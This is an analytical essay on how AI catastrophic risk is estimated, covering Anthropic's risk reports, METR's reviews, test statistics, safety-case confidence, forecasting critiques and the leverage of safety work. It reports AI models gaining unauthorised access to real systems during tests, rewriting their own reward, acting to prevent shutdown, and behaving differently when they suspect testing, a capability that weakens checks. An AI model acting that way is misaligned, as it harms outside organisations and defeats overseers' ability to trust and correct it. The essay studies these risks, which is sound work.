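Most of these judgements depend on a further claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behaviour. Finding no sign of a problem is reassuring only if the checks would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the checks never raise a false alarm. If they reveal such a goal 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance is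 still about 4%:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

A model that could deceive its testers would therefore weaken several parts of the argument at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It also warns that models' abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

### What METR concluded

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train well-behaved models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from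 the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusions.

Their agreement rests on limited ability, a reason that will no longer hold for later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used this reason in accepting that the risk from much weaker models was "very low". In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects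 lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was "very low", and agreed with it despite finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The models had become too good for the available tests to measure, so Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its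 own tests pointed the same way and because nobody had publicly reported that the model, which was already on sale, had automated any key field. The absence of such reports can only be observed after a model is released, so it can't help a company decide whether to release it.

Readers often cannot check such verdicts. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field needs to see such evidence before it can develop safety standards. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk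 even for the next few months.

### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

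If a model completes a thousand test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million test runs without a failure. Testing is a good way to rule out common failures, but a single rare failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

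Even the 0.3% limit assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run 50 tasks 20 times each, they have 1,000 runs. But if the result depends almost entirely on the task, those runs amount to only about 50 independent trials, and the limit rises to 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Treated as independent trials, those runs suggest a failure rate of 11% to 35% for that exercise. The rate for ordinary use is presumably far lower, because the testers had given the model internet access and it was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. But a thousand runs of an ordinary office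 task without a failure would not have revealed the problem.

Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, because recent models often suspect they are being tested (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a model suspected a test in 900 of its 1,000 clean runs, a cautious analyst would count only the other 100, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to 3%. METR (2026) raised the same concern about Anthropic's evidence for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

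Finally, testers can count only the failures they find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three of the four tests, but it missed a group of records that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

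Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because Anthropic's search included many records of unrelated work. Estimating risk requires the rate among occasions when the model had the opportunity to do harm, and nobody has a reliable count of those. The four cases were also not independent, because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

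### How confident can anyone be in the whole argument?

Barrett and colleagues tried to attach a probability to a safety case. They separate the claim from the confidence that the argument supports it. A developer could have little confidence in a strong claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", but more confidence in a weaker one, such as that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage.

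They examined a fragment of the cyber argument with seven parts, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer must be about 99.3% confident in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

To be 95% sure of a safety argument with seven parts, a developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each part. Adding up the seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same result, a total doubt of 4.9%. A developer who was 95% sure of each part would be only about 70% sure of the whole. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for any part that depends on a judgement about the future. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and with 100 parts the developer would need to be about 99.95% sure of each.

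A developer can be more confident in a claim when separate arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But the arguments are not independent if both assume that the model could not have deceived its testers.

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues used language models instead of a panel of human experts, which makes the procedure easy to repeat, but the answers may still be wrong. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence and thought trying was worthwhile mostly because it exposes weak points in the argument. They recommend that outsiders try to refute the argument, which is roughly what METR does.

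For a catastrophic harm, even 95% confidence leaves a lot of risk. Suppose an analyst is 95% confident in an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, and thinks the risk would be 10% if the argument were wrong:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

More than four-fifths of that total comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Further tests that halved the 0.1% would barely change the total, but a critic who halved the chance that the argument is wrong would cut the total by about 40%.

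### From single models to the world

Adding up the risks from all the models in use gives only an upper limit on the risk to the world. The actual figure depends on how correlated the models' failures are. Suppose 50 models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 4.9%, but if all 50 share a single flaw, so that either all of them cause a catastrophe or none do, it is 0.1%. A rating such as "low" does not give a probability for even one model, since one reader may take the word to mean 1% and another 0.01%.

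Some harms are also hard to assign to one model. In one of Anthropic's eight pathways, a model corrupts the data used to train its successors. An analyst who counted the resulting catastrophe against both the old model and the new one would count it twice, and one who looked only at what each model did within a few months of release might miss it. The sum also leaves out models that nobody has assessed.

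METR has been moving away from judging models one at a time. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR called its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 a big step forward in judging whether a new model could cause a catastrophic loss of control, but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the AI agents used internally at only four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) now considers regular assessments of whole companies more promising than assessments of single models at release. A company's models tend to share training methods and safeguards, so assessing them together makes it easier to spot a flaw they have in common.

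A judgement about today's models doesn't extend to later ones. If the risk from AI were 0.01% this year, 0.1% next year, 1% the year after and 10% the year after that, a developer could truthfully call this year's models very safe, yet the total risk over the four years would be about 11%. Someone who accepts Anthropic's rating of "low" risk for its July models can therefore accept Carlsmith's estimate of a 10% risk by 2070, or a much higher figure.

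## Is a single probability the right form of answer?

A percentage is clearer than a word such as "low", but it can make the forecaster seem to know more than they do. Some critics therefore think governments should not base policy on the existing estimates. Others would add a second number to show how much is unknown, or grade the evidence instead of giving a number.

### The case against using the estimates in policy

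The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They hold governments to a higher standard, because a government that restricts people's freedom must justify the restriction to the people it affects. A company that wants to release an AI model for anyone to download can reasonably ask why a speculative future risk should stop it. A forecaster could try to answer with an inductive, deductive or subjective estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

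Inductive estimates start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that AI differs from car insurance only in degree, since analysts always choose a reference class partly by intuition.

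Deductive estimates start from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory links progress in AI to a loss of human control. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI needs from comparisons with the human brain, but those predictions rest on much less certain assumptions and do not address control.

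That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants' written reasons included few quantitative models. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

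Narayanan and Kapoor add that a better model would not remove the guesswork, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. Safety cases have the same problem, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) found it in risks that scientists can calculate, such as the risk that a particle accelerator causes a disaster. This weakens the contrast between AI and other risks, because if some guesswork made an estimate unusable, governments could not use the accelerator calculations either.

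### Would a track record expose exaggeration?

A forecaster who cannot explain her estimate might still point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record cannot show whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The cautious forecaster does worse only on events with a true probability under 1%, and the Brier score hardly punishes her for those. Predicting *q* when the true probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty over all questions is:

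0.01 × (0.01² / 3) ≈ 0.0000003

They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a trillion questions before the better one was 95% likely to be ahead. With a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the number is about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events, so luck outweighs the difference between the forecasters. A test that used only very unlikely events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. So organisers could detect this kind of overestimate with a few hundred questions. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when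 they doubt, as Beard and colleagues did, that skill on other questions carries over to AI.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to report a number near the top of her range. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best by reporting about 0.5%. But that is the mean of the two, which is also the right figure for pricing a bet, so the rule has not distorted her answer. Selection is a better reason to suspect that estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

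### Which claims survive the replies

A month later, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, published a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much.

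One of her examples shows the value of numbers in a way she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at about one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Together, the last two numbers give:

1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

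The sceptic's risk from futures that include the cyberattack is ten times her total risk, which is impossible. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had said only that catastrophe was very unlikely and that an attack would worry her.

Hickman also defends forecasts of events without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Meanwhile, some news outlets published articles saying that Russia would not invade. This is one success, on a question that resolved within three months, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times before. It shows that forecasters can combine scattered evidence about an unusual event, which helps more with questions about the next few years of AI than with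 questions about extinction by 2100.

Aryeh Englander made a simpler objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If the estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is high, they are also too unreliable to show that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander agrees but asks whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a partial answer, that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reason not to restrict AI on weak evidence, but it isn't evidence for their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would make things worse.

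Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, thought the whole approach useless for a different reason. Analysts can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, and then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. This makes it hard to estimate the risk "without safety work". But estimating leverage does not require that baseline, since a government can compare two courses of action it might really take.

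Some of the critique still holds. A probability has no authority by itself, and an average of survey answers given without reasons should not decide a costly policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer superforecasters to AI experts holds up less well, because the two groups have since proved about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI. The objection that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify almost anything also has little force here because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

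### How estimates go wrong by factors of a thousand

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why sensible people's estimates can differ so much. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits the error. The probability of an event has no such lower limit. It could be one in a hundred or one in a hundred billion, and forecasters can't tell from everyday experience that they are off by a factor of a million.

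Trying to be humble can make an estimate worse. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. He treated his own ignorance as evidence that the event was fairly likely. The same mistake could inflate estimates of AI risk, but there is no scientific estimate of that risk to show by how much.

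Good data do not always help either. Researchers who catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks of that size occur. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. The slope of the trend also varied over the period, from 1.5 to 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion:

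10^(1.5 × 7) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰

The wording of a question can matter almost as much. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely AI is to cause extinction, the median answer was 2% in one answer format and one in 30 million in another, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of several hundred or more. titotal concludes that such estimates confuse more than they inform. That is fair for answers given in a few seconds, but people who spend weeks on the question can at least notice when two formats lead them to different numbers.

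### Belief and Plausibility

One response is to keep the numbers but separate what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. Lohn (2026) proposes this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He uses a branch of mathematics called evidence theory, or Dempster–Shafer theory.

Imagine you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is the next roll to show a star?

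- **Belief** counts only the evidence in favour. You know of one star among six sides, so Belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides cannot be stars, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden sides. If you looked at them, both numbers would equal the true probability.

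Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Very different triplets can give the same probability:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
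|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome still depends on chance. More research would be a waste of money, so a policymaker who trusts her should focus on changing the odds. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule out catastrophe. Here a policymaker should urgently want research, and may also want precautions until the results arrive.

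Triplets could also show where two people disagree. Lohn gives the example of a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% and a worried forecaster who puts it at 25%, roughly the starting medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Their triplets could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and differ only on how strong the evidence against it is. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn suggests that when policymakers ask how probable an event is, they also routinely ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

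His formula for probability leaves out ignorance, so an expert whose triplet is [0.001, 0, 0.999], with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, gets a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives about 50%, and would also change the 25% in the table's bottom row to about 50%. The triplet shows how little the expert knows, but it does not determine which single probability she should use.

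### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they are otherwise certain that there will be none, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn multiplies them to see how far they agree:

Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% and raises Plausibility to 32%. If the experts instead meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, there is no conflict, and each expert's evidence for catastrophe strengthens the other's.

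| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certain of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Do not know | Either | 32% | 100% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The rule assumes that each expert has separate evidence, and both sets of evidence point mostly towards safety, so together they make safety more likely than either does alone. But experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers. For such cases Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average and gives about 17% for these two experts.

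Strong conflict can produce stranger results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the main danger from AI is war and gives 1% to accidents, while another is 99% certain that it is loss of control and also gives 1% to accidents. Accidents are the only danger both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives accidents a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives them a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that none of them is always best.

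He also acknowledges the more basic problem that an expert has to make up *C*, *N* and *I* much as she would a probability, and that forecasters have had far more practice at calibrating probabilities. He argues that triplets communicate uncertainty better, but accepts that an ordinary probability may sometimes be the best tool. For a policymaker, the two extra questions are probably more useful than the combination rules, because an expert's answers show what she does not know even if nobody multiplies them.

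### Does every choice imply a probability?

A Bayesian can object that a decision-maker cannot act on a range of probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. A government that cares only about expected cost acts as if the risk is at least 1% if it buys the safeguard, and at most 1% if it declines. Waiting for better evidence counts as declining for now. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the same point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind their warnings. Doing nothing is one of the options, so decision-makers have to use the rough and contested probabilities available.

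Many philosophers nevertheless defend imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion as a set or range of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value. The main motivation is the difference between the balance of evidence and the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with an untested coin that may be biased. A strict Bayesian may give heads 50% in both cases. With imprecise probabilities, the tested coin gets 50% and the untested coin gets the whole range from 0% to 100%.

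Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this flexibility leads to bad decisions. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them. With a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to refuse both. But taking both guarantees a $5 gain, which you give up by refusing. You could avoid this by always acting on the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then you would bet exactly like someone whose single probability is 45%, so having a range would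 make no difference to your choices.

Defenders have several answers. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* disputes Elga's conclusion, and Elga later acknowledged that at least one decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. That rule has odd consequences in other cases, and some philosophers prefer to accept that refusing both is permissible. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that behaviour alone does not show what a person thinks. Someone who has to choose between two jobs may pick one without having a view about which is better. A small pay rise at one job would decide the matter for someone who thinks the jobs equally good, but might not for someone who cannot compare them. Similarly, a government that buys the safeguard has acted as if the risk is at least 1%, but that does not mean it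 has evidence for any particular number.

A range can also be too wide to learn from. If you start with the whole range from 0% to 100%, ordinary Bayesian updating leaves you with the same range however much evidence arrives, a problem called belief inertia. A slightly narrower range avoids this. Suppose you start between 10% and 80% and then see evidence that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Your new range is 50% to 97%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise probabilities.

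The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to. The $1 billion safeguard is worth buying if the risk is anywhere between 2% and 20%, so an official with that range doesn't need a single number. If her range is 0.1% to 20%, she has to narrow it, adopt a rule for acting under a range of probabilities, or pick a number. The Bayesians are right that she must choose, but as the defenders of ranges point out, she can honestly report that her evidence did not settle the choice.

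### Grading the evidence instead

Regulators who distrust all these numbers can instead ask how good the evidence is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies published in 2024 and 2025. It focused on AI systems that resist human control in order to gain power, and identified eight properties, taken from published scenarios, that could make this possible.

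Three of them rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly "proceed with caution" ratings made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study found, and mostly "reasonable" ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies on each property and checked how much the grade would change if the raters were stricter or more generous.

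| Property of the AI system | Studies | Grade | Stricter to more generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: plans and acts by itself | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: copies itself and keeps the copies running | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learns a wrong goal that worked well in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
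| Persuasion: changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploits flaws in its training reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resists shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knows what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
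| Strategic deception: misleads people to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The grades depend on details that a percentage would hide. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models learned to cheat on a series of tasks that made cheating increasingly easy. Some then rewrote their own reward without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate the behavior. Uuk and colleagues called the evidence weak because the setting was artificial. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in imagined crises and found that they would act to prevent their own shutdown. But the models could protect their goals only by causing harm, so they may just have been solving the problem they were given.

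Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and stress that this is not a probability and does not mean "unlikely". They do not combine the eight grades, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties interact. They recommend steady investment in realistic tests, independent evaluators and monitoring of systems already in use, rather than dismissal or short-term alarm. They also advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. Researchers cannot responsibly release a dangerous system to see whether it escapes control, so even the best evidence about loss of control may always look weaker than the evidence about simpler dangers.

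This method also has limitations. A grade of "speculative" can mean that the only studies were poor, or that two decent studies disagreed, as they did on autonomous replication. The evidence covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025. The grade for situational awareness already looks out of date, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues describe their results as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

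Grades are also a poor basis for comparing interventions. A regulator told to give loss of control "proportionate" attention still has to decide how much money to spend, and cannot calculate an intervention's leverage from a change in grade from "weakly plausible" to "speculative". Ranges work better. If a safeguard would halve a risk of existential catastrophe that lies somewhere between 2% and 20%, it would remove between 1 and 10 percentage points, or 10,000 to 100,000 microdooms. The regulator can prefer it to a safeguard that costs the same and would remove at most 5,000 microdooms, without knowing where in the range the risk lies.

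## How is the effect of an intervention on the risk calculated?

Once a regulator knows that a safeguard would halve a risk, she can work out what it is worth. Finding out whether it would halve the risk is harder. Most estimates of leverage use some version of this formula:

leverage = size of the risk × proportion the work removes × chance that nobody else would have done the work

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 10%. A research project would remove 0.1% of that risk, and there is a 40% chance that nobody else would do the project:

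10% × 0.1% × 40% = 0.004%, or 40 microdooms

Analysts usually take the first number from surveys or forecasting tournaments. They mostly have to guess the other two.

The formula also leaves out how long the effect lasts. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, treats an intervention as removing a fraction of each year's risk for a set number of years. A law that limits computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for 20 years, or 18.2% in total. Halving the yearly risk for all 20 years lowers the total by 8.7 percentage points, but halving it for only the first five lowers the total by 2.1.

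### The next researcher and the average researcher

A donor or job-seeker wants to know what one more grant or person would achieve, which economists call the marginal effect. Dividing everything a field achieves by the number of people in it gives the average effect. The average is usually larger, because people tend to do the most promising work first. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, warns that donors who rely on average or past results may keep funding work after its best opportunities are gone.

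A simple model from 2023 shows how big the gap can be. It assumes that the reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on AI safety, up to 20 percentage points at 100,000 people:

reduction with *n* people = 0.2 × ln(*n*) / ln(100,000)

The model put the workforce at 350. By this formula, those 350 people reduce the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. The 351st person adds much less:

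0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496, or 49.6 microdooms

The logarithm makes sense if researchers will solve the problem once their total effort passes some unknown threshold, and each doubling of effort is equally likely to reach it. Each doubling then removes the same amount of risk, which is 1.2 percentage points in this model. The first doubling after 2023 would take 350 more people and the next would take 700, so each additional person reduces the risk by less.

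However, the curve oddly implies that the first 316 people achieve half of what 100,000 people could. That shape doesn't fit the view that the field had barely started in 2023.

The answer also depends heavily on the ceiling, meaning the largest reduction the field could achieve, and on how many people already work in it. This table gives the microdooms that one more person averts:

| Ceiling at 100,000 people | 350 people now | 1,100 people now | 10,000 people now |
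|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 49.6 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 percentage points | 12.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 percentage point | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

A 2025 estimate put the workforce at about 1,100, which makes the middle column more realistic than the first. The ceiling cannot exceed the total risk, so someone who puts that risk at 5% cannot use the top row. The size of the ideal workforce matters much less. Raising it from 100,000 to a million, with the same 20-point ceiling, lowers the 351st person's effect only from 49.6 to 41.3 microdooms.

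Other curves give other answers. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people removed 10 percentage points in a straight line, each newcomer would avert about 10 microdooms. Some analysts assume instead that each doubling of all the research ever done removes 5% of the remaining risk. With a 10% risk and 15,000 researcher-years of past work, one more year of research averts about half a microdoom:

10% × (1 − 0.95^log₂(15,001/15,000)) ≈ 0.00005%

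At that rate, a 20-year career averts about 10 microdooms.

In these models researchers are interchangeable, but a few people may do most of the important work. If 10% of researchers produce 90% of the results, the other 90% average about one-ninth of the overall mean. A newcomer who doesn't know how good she will be should use the mean to estimate her own effect, and switch to a much lower number if she learns that she is typical.

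Nobody has measured any of these curves, because researchers cannot observe the risk or how it changes as the field grows. Returns could even rise for a while, for example if a project needs 50 people before it produces anything.

### Would someone else have done it?

Someone who takes a job in AI safety usually takes it from the next-best candidate. Suppose she would avert 50 microdooms in the job and the runner-up would have averted 40. Her direct contribution is 10. But the runner-up now does something else, and if he finds another safety job and averts 25 microdooms there, the total gain is 35. If she would otherwise have done work that averted 5, the gain from her decision is 30:

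(50 − 40) + 25 − 5 = 30 microdooms

The answer would be only 5 if the runner-up left the field. An estimate of 50 microdooms is too high in both cases. Adding up everyone's separate claims also gives too high an estimate, because two people may take credit for the same work.

Grants raise the same problem. If another foundation would have paid for a project anyway, a donor's real effect is whatever that foundation does with the money it saves. A grant can also have a larger effect than it appears to if it persuades a second funder to join. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains the model behind a fund the group launched in 2026, says these effects are hard to model because there is little data on what other funders would have done. Rethink Priorities expects the crowding out of other funders to matter more in well-funded fields, where several donors could make the same grant.

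The 2026 model accounts for diminishing returns by allocating money in steps of $2 million and lowering its estimate of a fund's cost-effectiveness after each step. But it does not distinguish whether cost-effectiveness falls because extra money becomes less likely to achieve anything or because it becomes more likely to do harm.

### Work that might raise the risk

The proportion in the leverage formula can be negative, which means the intervention raises the risk. Rethink Priorities allowed for this in an earlier model from 2023, which compares causes by simulating many possible futures. For a small AI alignment project, the default settings gave a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect would be good. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 25 would lower the risk and about 11 would raise it.

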